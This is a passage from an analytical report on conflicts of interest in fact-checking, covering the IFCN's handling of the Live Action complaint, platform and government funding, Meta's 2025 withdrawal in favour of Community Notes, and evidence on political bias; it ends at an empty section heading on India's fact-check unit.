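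Two of the doctors who reviewed the claim had ties that Health Feedback had not mentioned. BuzzFeed News reported that Daniel Grossman sat on the board of the NARAL Pro-Choice America Foundation and that Robyn Schickler was a fellow with Physicians for Reproductive Health, which works to improve access to abortion. Each tie gave critics grounds to doubt the reviewer's neutrality, though neither was a payment from an interested company.

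On 11 September four Republican senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to demand an immediate correction and an end to the restrictions on Live Action. Senator Josh Hawley's office announced the letter in *Senators Hawley, Cruz, Cramer, and Braun Blast Facebook for Censoring Pro-Life Content* (2019). Facebook removed the fact-checks the same day while the IFCN investigated, giving the complainants much of what they wanted before anyone had examined whether the verdict was wrong.

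The IFCN (2019) sent Science Feedback a questionnaire and asked for answers and documents within a week. It also brought in an outside assessor, Sarphan Uzunoglu, who taught journalism at the Lebanese American University and had no history of advocacy on abortion. Uzunoglu reviewed the fact-check, how Health Feedback had selected the claim, and Science Feedback's ten most recent fact-checks. The IFCN's managers and advisory board based their conclusions on this review and Science Feedback's answers.

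At the end of September, the IFCN upheld the verdict and found no bias in it, and no systemic bias in the selection of claims. But it concluded that Science Feedback's failure to disclose the two affiliations and to make the reviewers' role clear "fell short of the standards required of IFCN signatories".

Science Feedback kept its status and faced no penalty. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Science Feedback ‘Fell Short’ Of International Fact-Checking Network's Standards* reports that, according to a Poynter spokesman, the organisation had not violated the code because its science editor had written the fact-check and the doctors had only reviewed the evidence. It is difficult to see how an organisation can fall short of a code's required standards without violating the code. The outcome would have been easier to understand if the warning had counted as a minor breach.

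The fact-check did improve. Science Feedback added both affiliations and deleted a sentence in which Schickler had said that all reasons for seeking an abortion are valid, a moral opinion rather than medical evidence. Before the findings, it had already added a note to Schickler's account of treating patients whose severe nausea in pregnancy led to an abortion, explaining that such cases are extremely uncommon where modern care is available. These details suggest that a reviewer's commitments can affect the supporting material even when the conclusion is correct. They do not affect the verdict, since one genuine medical emergency is enough to refute "never".

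The inquiry did not win over Live Action. Rose called the fact-checking system "corrupt", according to Fox News. The inquiry also gave the IFCN no control over the label on Facebook. It did help people who had not already made up their minds, because they could now read an outside assessment and see the reviewers' affiliations. A line disclosing those affiliations on the day of publication would have served them better. Live Action had a legitimate grievance about the omission, even though the verdict was correct.

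The IFCN said it would address some of the issues in the revision of its code that was already under way. The criterion on sources' interests now appears under both fairness and sources. Nobody barred the reviewers from further work. Health Feedback's *Daniel Grossman* lists Grossman as a reviewer on another Live Action claim in July 2022. Letting the reviewers continue is defensible in a field where many of the people with relevant expertise also have strong views, provided readers know about those views.

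### The IFCN's own funders

The IFCN has a conflict of interest too. Its decisions determined who could earn money from Meta, and Meta was one of its largest funders, as the IFCN's *Comparative Income Statement* shows:

| Year | Total income | From Meta | From Google and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $899,152 | None listed | $299,348 (33%) |
| 2022 | $3,107,729 | $1,145,000 (37%) | $444,301 (14%) |
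| 2023 | $2,525,747 | $865,000 (34%) | $573,546 (23%) |

The figures for Google are probably too low. The 2023 accounts list another $573,033 for the Global Fact Check Fund without a funder. This presumably came from the $13.2 million that, according to Tubefilter, Google and YouTube granted to Poynter and the IFCN. If so, Meta and Google together supplied about 80% of the network's income that year. The statement does not list TikTok, although the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, thanked it as a sponsor of the network's 2024 conference. Some of TikTok's money may be in a line for conference sponsorship by "multiple organizations".

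Because of these payments, the IFCN might hesitate to reject the only plausible candidate in a country where Meta needed a partner. It might also avoid writing rules that Meta would dislike, such as a ban on contracts that exclude politicians from fact-checking. And it would have reason to preserve Meta's programme, which made the IFCN's accreditation valuable.

The IFCN also gives grants to organisations it accredits, and in 2025 it supported 53% of the signatories that answered its survey, according to Poynter (2026). It is part of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, a signatory and Meta partner. PolitiFact received $19,660 from the IFCN's coronavirus grants, which Meta financed. The sum is small, but Poynter housed the accreditor, an accredited fact-checker and a grant scheme that distributed Meta's money.

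The main safeguard is that outside assessors make the first judgment. The advisory board's members are unpaid, and they do not vote on their own organisations. But a fact-checker may still vote on a competitor, or on a friend who will soon vote on the fact-checker's own renewal. Under the rules in the IFCN's *Advisory Board*, only members from signatory organisations vote on applications. Up to four independent members, who have no accreditation to protect, vote on other decisions but not on applications, where their independence would be most useful.

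The IFCN also publishes its income and names its funders. It cannot join its own code because it does not publish fact-checks, so it offers what its *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement* describes as a comparable level of transparency. However, no outside assessor reviews the IFCN's disclosures, as one does for signatories. The published safeguards also do not limit how much of the IFCN's income one company may provide.

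A limit would be feasible for accreditation, which is cheap. In 2023 applicants paid $44,855 in fees and assessments cost $55,250, so fees covered about four-fifths of the assessors' bill, but not the salaries of the staff who ran the process. Most of the money from Meta and Google went to other activities, such as grants and training. In 2020, according to Orsek and Ozsoy, the IFCN covered the shortfall between fees and assessments with money from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. For a modest sum, it could permanently keep the funding of assessments separate from Meta's and Google's money.

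There is no known case in which Meta influenced an accreditation decision. The Live Action findings are mildly reassuring. The IFCN upheld a verdict that Facebook had just taken down under political pressure, but the IFCN's 2019 accounts list no money from Meta. Its director's criticism of Facebook's opinion policy in 2020 is better evidence of independence, since Meta was funding the IFCN's coronavirus work at about that time. Poynter reported that at the 2024 conference, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa told an applauding audience that Meta and TikTok funded fact-checking because they "wanted distance" from doing it themselves. Platform money evidently did not prevent public criticism. Expelling a signatory that Meta relied on would be a harder test, and the public record does not show that the IFCN has faced that decision.

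### Experiments on disclosing a conflict

The IFCN responds to most of these conflicts with disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include it. Disclosure costs little and doesn't require anyone to give up money, but it does not necessarily protect the people who receive the advice.

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimate was high. The researchers told only some of the volunteers about this conflict.

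Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Disclosure therefore added roughly as much bias as the conflict itself had. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so they ended up worse off than if nobody had told them.

The researchers offer two explanations. An adviser who expects listeners to be sceptical may exaggerate more to compensate. Disclosure can also make an adviser feel morally entitled to exaggerate, because the listener has been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found support for both explanations in further experiments, including one in which people estimated house prices.

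One objection is that these advisers had no reputation to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) ran a coin-jar version of the experiment in which advisers did have reputational concerns. They still concluded that mandatory disclosure could make the problem worse, and suggested that such a requirement may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge the conflicting findings and accept that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the perverse effects. However, they argue that disclosure looks best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors with a conflict of interest often don't realise that it affects them, and their patients can't easily tell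 either. Cain is defending a line of research he helped to start, but the point seems sound. Fact-checkers are probably more like the doctors, since few would knowingly publish a false rating to please a funder.

This finding may apply only partly to an organisation that publishes its funders. The advisers in the original experiment were under an extreme form of contingent payment, in which every extra dollar of exaggeration could raise their earnings. Meta paid Full Fact by the amount of work, whatever the rating. A fact-checker also publishes its evidence, so an exaggerated verdict is easier to catch than an inflated guess about a jar. Finally, a list of funders on a separate web page is a much weaker warning than a notice that comes with the advice, which makes a moral licence less likely but also makes readers less likely to adjust for the conflict.

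The experiments give no good reason to keep funders secret, because they measured only how disclosure affects the two people in a transaction. A public list of funders also helps journalists, researchers and rival organisations, who can look for patterns across many verdicts. An organisation may also decline a payment that it would have to disclose. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that a conflict becomes harmless once readers know about it. The same caution applies to AI evaluators that disclose financial dependence under the AEF-1 standard, particularly because their readers can rarely check the evidence themselves.

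The 2011 paper also found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. Health Feedback did something similar during the Live Action dispute, when it added a comment from Alexis Shub, an obstetrician in Melbourne for whom it listed no advocacy ties. Shub agreed with Grossman and Schickler that abortion is sometimes necessary to save a woman's life. For a reader who distrusted them, her agreement was more informative than a note about their affiliations.

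## Meta's withdrawal in 2025: effects on fact-checkers' finances and credibility

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "get rid of fact-checkers" in the United States. Meta would replace them with Community Notes, a system modelled on X's, in which volunteers write short corrections and rate each other's. The decision ended Meta's contracts with ten American partners, according to Catalanello and Sanders (2025), writing for PolitiFact, one of those partners. Meta began testing the notes in March. About three weeks later, it started publishing them and closed the American fact-checking programme.

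### Zuckerberg's reasons and the fact-checkers' reply

*Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) transcribes Zuckerberg's video. In it, he said that Meta's moderation had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship, and that the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. He also said that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created", but he gave no example of a biased rating and no measure of trust.

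Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, was a little more specific on Fox News that morning, complaining of political bias by fact-checkers "in what they choose to fact-check and how". When one of the hosts pointed out that these were Meta's own fact-checkers, Kaplan replied that the idea had been for them to be independent.

Two days later more than 100 fact-checking organisations signed the International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025). They wrote that Meta had never let them remove a post or an account, and that Meta's own staff decided how to label or demote whatever the fact-checkers rated false. Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that "Meta always held the cards." Several of the organisations had suggested less intrusive labels, to avoid even the appearance of censorship, but Meta had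 not acted on the suggestions.

The fact-checkers were right that Meta controlled the penalties. This is a good defence against the charge of censorship, but it does little to answer the charge of bias. The fact-checkers knew that a "false" rating would normally cut a post's reach. If their ratings had favoured one party, Meta's penalties would have favoured it too.

Many people suspected a political motive. Trump had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, Trump said "Probably, yeah". Statements by Meta's executives are better evidence, because Trump was guessing and his answer flattered him. Zuckerberg said in the same video that the company would work with Trump against foreign governments that restrict American platforms, and Kaplan told Fox that having a new president "makes a difference". The accusation of bias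 could be true even if Meta had a political motive, but such a motive is a reason to want evidence for the accusation.

### The programme outside the United States

Meta had partners in about 119 countries when Zuckerberg spoke, and many expected to lose their contracts soon. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) predicted a worldwide phase-out by 2026. As of late 2026, however, Meta has closed the programme only in the United States. On its *Community Notes* page, updated that September, Meta promises "no changes to other countries at this time" beyond tests in Latin America.

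The tests began on 9 September 2026 in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela. Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. Paid fact-checking continues during the tests, and the public does not see the notes. Meta says it will publish them and move away from fact-checkers once it is confident that the system works, but it has set no date. The American precedent suggests that this last stage could be quick.

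Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, urged it not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). The board pointed out that the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. It had earlier advised against introducing them in highly polarised countries or those with organised disinformation networks. According to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026), the IFCN thinks Meta is ignoring that advice in Nicaragua, El Salvador, Ecuador and Venezuela.

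American experience supports the board's doubts. Meta publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful, and such agreement is hard to reach on the most divisive claims. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that Agence France-Presse's American bureau had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old American programme. Both statements can be true, because volunteers may be correcting different posts from those the bureau debunked.

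The notes improve on the old programme in one respect, because volunteers can write them on politicians' posts, which Meta had barred its paid partners from rating. But volunteers can't add notes to advertisements, and a note does not reduce a post's reach.

### Revenue and staff

The best financial figures come from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN)'s annual surveys of its signatories. In each of the last two surveys, 141 organisations responded, though not all answered every question. The IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025.

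| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme, as published | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of revenue from grants, as published | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Organisations in Meta's programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Organisations whose revenue fell | 15.6% | 45.3% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Organisations that added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |

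The published averages suggest that Meta's share dropped by 11 percentage points, but the IFCN most likely averaged each source of income over only the organisations that entered a figure for it. Each organisation's answers for 2025 had to total 100%, so the averages across all organisations should also total 100%. Instead, they add up to about 128% for 2025, and the 2024 averages add up to about 172%. Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, a count of the world's fact-checkers by the Duke Reporters' Lab, takes the 2024 figure for Meta to cover only organisations in Meta's programme.

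The surveys also asked organisations what share of their revenue came from Meta, in ranges such as 26–50% or 51–75%, which allows a rough check. At the midpoint of each range, Meta's partners received about half their revenue from the company in both years. If organisations outside the programme are counted as zero, the average for all respondents was about 31% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. The real fall was therefore probably nearer three percentage points than eleven, mostly because fewer organisations took part in the programme.

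A small fall makes sense because Meta had ended only its American contracts. Such a small fall also means that Meta's withdrawal cannot explain most of the financial trouble fact-checkers reported for 2025. Some had lost funding from TikTok, and the American government had ended many of its grants. That year, 18.2% of organisations said they had lost an agreement with a technology platform, far fewer than the 45.3% whose revenue fell.

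The survey's most quoted finding is that 76% of organisations were financially vulnerable (67.2%) or in crisis (8.8%). The IFCN defined a vulnerable organisation as one that was still operating but had a structural weakness, such as relying on a single funder or on short grants. An organisation with a healthy income from one donor could therefore count as vulnerable. The question was also new, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The staff cuts are firmer evidence of harm. If anything, the survey understates them, because organisations that had closed could not respond.

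The number of fact-checking projects has fallen much less than these figures might suggest. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. But a project that has dismissed half its staff still counts as one project, so the total lags behind any decline in the amount of work.

The clearest casualty was Logically Facts, based in Ireland, which stopped publishing after it lost its revenue from Meta and TikTok. The causes of other closures and cutbacks are less clear. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after its writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. American fact-checking has also lost much of its conservative wing since Zuckerberg accused it of bias. The Daily Caller stopped updating its Check Your Fact site in April 2025, the month Meta's American programme closed.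 The Dispatch promised to continue without Meta's money but has published almost nothing in its fact-check section since October 2025, though its editor hopes to restart it.

Fact-checkers may also be changing what they cover. The share of organisations that mostly check political claims rose from 11% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, while the share that mostly check non-political online rumours fell from 31.4% to 24.1%. This is roughly what one would expect if Meta's money had drawn the field towards rumours. However, the rise in the political share amounts to about a dozen organisations, the respondents were not all the same in both years, and the IFCN's earlier report gave the 2024 political share as 9.3%, not 11%.

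### Public trust and the parties

American opinion of fact-checkers was already divided by party in 2019, when 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Zuckerberg was therefore right that a large part of the public distrusted them. The survey does not show that Meta's programme caused the distrust, since many Republicans also distrusted the news organisations that fact-checkers came from.

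More recent evidence looks more favorable to fact-checkers but is limited. In a poll taken after Meta's announcement and cited by the International Fact-Checking Network, nearly two-thirds of American adults supported having independent fact-checkers review social media posts. The network says this held "regardless of political affiliation" but gives no figures by party. People can also support independent fact-checking and still distrust PolitiFact. Meta published a more relevant figure in 2021, when it reported that 63% of people who had seen its warning screens thought it applied them fairly.

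We cannot tell from any of these polls whether fact-checkers destroyed more trust than they created. To find out, pollsters would need to have asked comparable people the same question before and after the programme began, and preferably to have compared them with people who never saw a label.

Catalanello and Sanders cite a 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* which found that even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, warning labels reduced belief in false news by nearly 13% and sharing of it by nearly 17%.

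### Studies of political bias

How much people trust fact-checkers doesn't establish whether they are biased. Kaplan accused them of bias both in choosing which claims to check and in rating those claims, and each accusation needs different evidence.

Suppose Republicans post 60 widely shared falsehoods and Democrats post 20. A fact-checker that picks posts purely by their reach will check about three times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones. If each side had posted 40, the same 3:1 ratio would be strong evidence of bias. A count of fact-checks by party therefore can't show whether fact-checkers are biased without an estimate, made by someone else, of how many falsehoods each party posted.

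Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, tried to measure bias without such an estimate. They collected fact-checks published between 2018 and 2023 by three American and three Indian organisations. They then used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to classify whether each one helped a politician's or party's image, hurt it or did neither. The score for each politician or party was the number of positive portrayals minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total, so −1 means that every portrayal was negative.

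All three American organisations came out harsher on Republicans. Trump scored −0.48 at both PolitiFact and Check Your Fact, and −0.61 at Snopes. Negativity towards the Republican Party was about four times that towards the Democrats at PolitiFact, six times at Check Your Fact and seven times at Snopes.

The researchers conclude that fact-checkers depart from neutrality, but this depends on their assumption that a neutral organisation would praise and criticise all politicians equally. By that standard, an accurate fact-checker covering one honest politician and one habitual liar would be biased. The result for Check Your Fact is especially hard to explain by liberal bias, because the site belonged to the conservative Daily Caller and its ratio was higher than PolitiFact's. Either a conservative publisher ran a site biased against its own side, or there was more to correct on that side.

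The second explanation has independent support. Alexios Mantzarlis, the IFCN's founding director, said that what Zuckerberg called bias reflects the right's greater sharing of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Mantzarlis had helped Meta set up the programme and was not neutral, but Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 election and found that Trump's supporters shared far more links to low-quality news sites. To avoid relying on fact-checkers, they also had ordinary people judge the sites' quality. The difference remained when the judges were politically balanced, and even when all of them were Republicans.

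This makes an unequal number of fact-checks unsurprising, but it does not show that the imbalance was the right size. If one side shared three times as much misinformation but received six times as many fact-checks, the checking would still be biased against that side. Links to low-quality news sites are also only a rough guide to how many individual posts deserved checking.

The evidence on ratings mildly favours fact-checkers. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The raw ratings differed in about 30% of cases, a figure that Singh and colleagues cite as a sign of disagreement. But most of these were small differences between the two rating scales, and after adjusting for them, Lee and colleagues found only one real conflict. Two organisations with the same political leanings could agree and both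 be wrong, so this is better evidence of consistency than of fairness.

If the selection was skewed, Meta's own software and rules may have caused some of the skew, because they shaped what its partners checked. Meta was in the best position to find out, since it held the full record of suggested posts, ratings and appeals, but Zuckerberg cited none of it.

### Whether the accusation did harm of its own

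An accusation of bias from a funder is unusually hard to answer. Outsiders are likely to assume that a company which paid for the work for eight years knows what was wrong with it. The fact-checkers had little data with which to reply, and some could not even discuss the money. In the Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact*, several organisations cited non-disclosure agreements when asked how much of their funding came from Meta. (Meta had itself funded the institute in the past.)

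Ana Brakus of the Croatian organisation Faktograf told the Reuters Institute that threatening emails began to arrive as soon as Meta made its announcement. Tommaso Canetta of Facta News in Italy expected the charge of censorship to give "more weapons" to people who already wanted to harass fact-checkers. But working with Meta had attracted hostility even while the company was praising its partners. In a survey Faktograf published in 2023, most of the 41 participating European outlets said attacks had become more frequent since they joined the programme.

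The wider figures show no general surge in harassment. The share of organisations reporting harassment or threats fell from 78% in 2024 to 65% in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network, although 24.1% said such incidents had become more frequent. In the same survey, 62% said their audience had grown. Neither figure measures credibility, because harassment comes from a hostile minority and audiences may have grown more because of short videos than because of trust. Still, if Zuckerberg's words had caused a collapse in public confidence, these figures would probably show some sign of it.

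The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center's experience shows how hard it is to separate lost credibility from lost money. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports the account its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, gave at an IFCN webinar in April 2026. Meta had been the centre's main source of revenue, and Baatar's other organisation also lost American government funding. To keep the centre going, she began working with government bodies and private companies, including on a successful anti-scam campaign with the police, while trying to protect its editorial independence.

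Baatar's account is one person's testimony about money, and she is not reported as saying that Mongolians trusted the centre less after Zuckerberg's video. Her account does suggest that credibility could suffer over time, since a fact-checker that works with the police may find it awkward to check police statements. It also raises a question about Meta's assurance that nothing has changed outside the United States. Francisco refers to "scaled back contracts" with Meta, so the company may be spending less in some countries without closing the programme.

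The accusation may also have made it harder to replace Meta's money. Ryan reported in 2025 that Meta's US decision had made it difficult to raise funds from foundations and other large donors. Some donors may have worried about supporting work that the president and one of the world's largest companies called censorship. Others may have had too many applicants at once. No published evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

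Many fact-checkers still want the platforms back. At the IFCN's conference in June 2026, its director, Angie Drobnic Holan, told the absent technology companies that "we would welcome you back" (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Organisations outside the United States with Meta contracts had an obvious reason to answer Zuckerberg politely, because Meta could still end those contracts. Most of them seem not to have softened their response, since many signed the open letter that called his accusation false.

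## Fact-checkers paid or run by governments

Within weeks of Zuckerberg's announcement in early 2025 that Meta would pull back, the United States government, another large funder, stopped most of its grants supporting fact-checkers abroad.

The conflict of interest created by government money depends on whose claims the fact-checkers check. US government grants helped organisations in countries such as Kosovo and Serbia check foreign propaganda and claims by local politicians. The French state gives money to Agence France-Presse, which checks claims by and about French ministers. India's government runs its own fact-checking unit inside its press office.

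### The American cuts of 2025

Much of the American money came from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the country's main aid agency, and the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a non-governmental organisation that the US government funds. In *Will the future of fact-checking flourish or founder?* (2025), Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, recalls a development official telling her that fact-checking encouraged fact-based debate and therefore stable societies.

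The sums were large for the field. Before Donald Trump returned to office, the government's aid request for 2025 included $268 million for independent media, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Cuts Starve Internet Watchdogs That Fight Disinformation* (2025). NED gave media outlets $51 million in 2022, according to ICIJ's *Foreign aid freeze decimates investigative news outlets internationally* (2025). Most of this money supported journalism other than fact-checking.

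In January 2025 Trump halted foreign aid pending a 90-day review. NED said that most of its money did not count as foreign aid, but by February it could not access its Treasury accounts, Michigan Public (2025) reported. It later secured that year's funding through a legal challenge. But its $286 million in annual grants remained at risk that November because the 2026 budget was still uncertain, according to Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025).

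Hibrid.Info, a fact-checker in Kosovo, had hired extra people for the parliamentary election of 9 February. On 24 January the American embassy and the National Democratic Institute told it that they were immediately cutting about 80% of its funding, and it ended a television show and its media literacy work. The institute is a nonprofit that had passed on money from USAID and the State Department, so most of Hibrid.Info's funding came from one government. A funding page that listed the embassy and the institute as separate donors would have made its income look safer than it was.

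Other organisations lost less, or faced losses from more than one funder. USAID had provided up to 30% of the budget of the Belarusian Investigative Center, which documents disinformation from exile in Lithuania. Fact-checkers in the Balkans lost NED grants while worrying about their contracts with Meta. Those contracts had been worth at least €200,000 a year to most of Meta's partners in the region, according to Anastasova's *Fact-Checking Organisations in the Balkans after US Funding Cuts*. Vladimir Petreski of the Metamorphosis Foundation in North Macedonia said that the search for new funders took energy away from daily fact-checking. General news outlets also lost funding. One in Georgia wrote in The Kyiv Independent that it had lost $250,000, or 80% of its core budget.

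Many fact-checkers depend on one funder. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey for 2025, 56.9% of organisations got at least half their revenue from a single source. The network has since given grants to some of those affected, including Hibrid.Info and the Belarusian Investigative Center, but the average grant was only $30,000 (Poynter, *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis*).

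Washington's objection to these grants was broad, and no one has suggested that it cut them over a particular fact-check. Elon Musk, who was leading the government's cost-cutting, wrote that American money had funded "radical-left political parties & media around the world", according to The Star's *Eastern Europe's media in the crosshairs after USAID funding freeze* (2025). A fact-checker could have protected itself only by persuading a new administration that independent media abroad deserved support at all.

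The grants may also have influenced which subjects fact-checkers covered. In 2023 Hibrid.Info countered Russian propaganda that likened NATO's intervention in Kosovo to the invasion of Ukraine. Its American funder had an obvious interest in that argument. This doesn't make Hibrid.Info's work wrong, and a Kosovan fact-checker had its own reasons to cover the subject. But a foreign government is a disinterested funder only when the claims being checked don't involve it.

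### How opponents used the grants

On 25 February 2025, armed police arrived at the Belgrade offices of the Center for Research, Transparency and Accountability (CRTA), which publishes the fact-checking site Istinomer. Some staff could not leave for more than 24 hours, and others worked in shifts to photocopy thousands of pages for the police. The prosecutor said he was investigating possible corruption involving USAID money, and cited statements by Trump, Musk and the American secretary of state. According to Poynter (2025), there is no evidence that CRTA had broken the terms of its USAID contract.

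Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, was facing large protests at the time and blamed them on foreign-funded groups. He called USAID "a criminal organization", although SEE Check's *Authoritarian Opportunism* points out that his own government had been the largest recipient of USAID money in Serbia. SEE Check is a network of Balkan fact-checkers, so it was defending its colleagues. The prosecutor also said that the raid had been coordinated with the American government, but another Serbian fact-checker, Raskrikavanje, found that this was false.

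Officials elsewhere used similar arguments to justify legal restrictions. In Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia and Herzegovina, supporters of a "foreign agents" law cited alleged corruption at USAID as proof that the government should control civil society groups and independent media more tightly. In Georgia, the authorities opened investigations and threatened criminal liability under the country's own "foreign agents" law. The organisation behind the fact-checking site Myth Detector said the authorities demanded sensitive personal data about its partners, according to Poynter's *IFCN condemns state pressure on fact-checkers in Georgia*.

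Such pressure extends beyond a few countries. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 29.2% of organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities in 2025. The survey had not asked this question before, so the results can't show whether the American cuts made the pressure worse. It also did not ask whether officials had used foreign funding as the pretext.

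In the Philippines, much of the material used to attack grant recipients came from their own disclosures. Allauigan, writing for the Philippine fact-checker PressOne.PH, describes a campaign of about 300 posts between February and July 2025 that presented public records of USAID grants as evidence of a secret operation. The Chinese embassy in Manila later used the disclosed NED funding of the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, a news nonprofit, to question its independence. Allauigan's account is not disinterested either, since the article acknowledges support from Internews, an organisation that has itself distributed USAID money.

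VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checker, received $350,600 from NED between 2017 and 2021, according to Tiglao, in *Vera Files linked to US State Department unit behind ‘fact-checking’ outfits*. Tiglao, a hostile columnist, called this a colossal amount for a website with three editors and two technicians. It averages about $70,000 a year, which could be a large share of the budget if the newsroom is as small as Tiglao describes. It is fair to ask what would happen if VERA Files contradicted the American government, but the size of the grant doesn't show that any of its verdicts were wrong.

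Critics of foreign funding have a reasonable point. A state that decides which newsrooms in another country can afford staff has some influence on that country's politics, even if it never comments on an article. Many Americans would object if China paid for fact-checks of Congress. The sensible response is to disclose the funding and examine the fact-checks, which are public. Raids and "foreign agents" laws punish the recipient whether or not its work is accurate.

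Giving up foreign money may not make a fact-checker more independent either. Mediacentar, a media organisation in Sarajevo, told SEE Check that donors were essential for independent outlets in Bosnia because public funding there often comes with political influence.

### French and European public money

Agence France-Presse is better protected from political influence than most recipients of public money. The French state pays it partly for news subscriptions and partly to compensate it for its public-interest work. A 1957 law forbids the agency to take account of influences that could compromise its accuracy, and bars any political group from controlling it. The state still has representatives on its board and negotiates its funding. A minister who disliked a fact-check could not lawfully change it, but the agency's managers know they will have to negotiate funding with the state again.

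The European Union funds fact-checkers less directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, helps fund the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of national and regional hubs where fact-checkers work with universities and other partners. TheJournal, the Irish site that defended its work for Meta, belongs to one of these hubs. Groups of organisations compete for time-limited grants. EU money has also reached newsrooms in the Philippines through intermediaries, including Internews and the IFCN, according to Allauigan.

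The Commission chooses the topic of each call for proposals and the winning applicants, but it does not assign or approve individual fact-checks. The observatory's governing bodies are also formally independent of public authorities. This separation protects verdicts better than the choice of subjects. If the Commission offers money for work on Russian disinformation, fact-checkers will probably do more of that work and have less time for, say, the Commission's own claims about migration. Ana Brakus of Faktograf told Anastasova that fact-checkers crucially need core funding for verification itself, not money for side projects. Core funding would also leave them freer to choose their subjects.

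These formal safeguards don't show whether fact-checkers treat a government more gently because it pays them, which has to be tested empirically. Researchers could test Meta's partners by comparing paid and unpaid fact-checkers' ratings of the same claims, but this could be difficult in France because the state also subsidises newspapers. The American cuts may allow another test. If grants had been softening verdicts on American claims, organisations that lost them should have become harsher afterwards. Researchers would need to compare these organisations with fact-checkers that never took American money, since a new administration was making new claims and everyone's verdicts may have changed.

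### The IFCN's rule on state control and state money

The IFCN added a ban on state-controlled media when it revised its code in April 2020, according to Poynter (2020). Under the IFCN's eligibility rule, an organisation with government funding can still become a signatory if the funding is for public service journalism and the assessor finds "clear and unambiguous separation of editorial control from state or political influence". The same test applies to money from political parties and other political sources.

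The assessor therefore has to work out who makes the editorial decisions. The code requires every applicant to publish a statement explaining its structure, who exercises editorial control and how. The applicant must also not be affiliated with any party or politician. State funding alone does not disqualify an applicant, since Agence France-Presse was among the signatories when the revised code took effect.

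This distinction seems right, since a ban on all state money would exclude some careful organisations and push others towards platforms or foreign donors. But the rule does not limit the share of income that a government may provide, or address how easily the government could withdraw it. Assessors can read a statement about editorial control much more easily than they can detect an editor's worry about next year's grant. A fact-checker could pass and still be forced to close by a single budget decision, as nearly happened to Hibrid.Info.

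Government units would generally fail at the first step of becoming signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network, because the state controls their work. When the network added a "government-affiliated" category to its survey for 2025, nobody chose it. Because the survey covered only signatories, this result is expected and does not show how many governments run fact-checking units.

### India's fact-check unit

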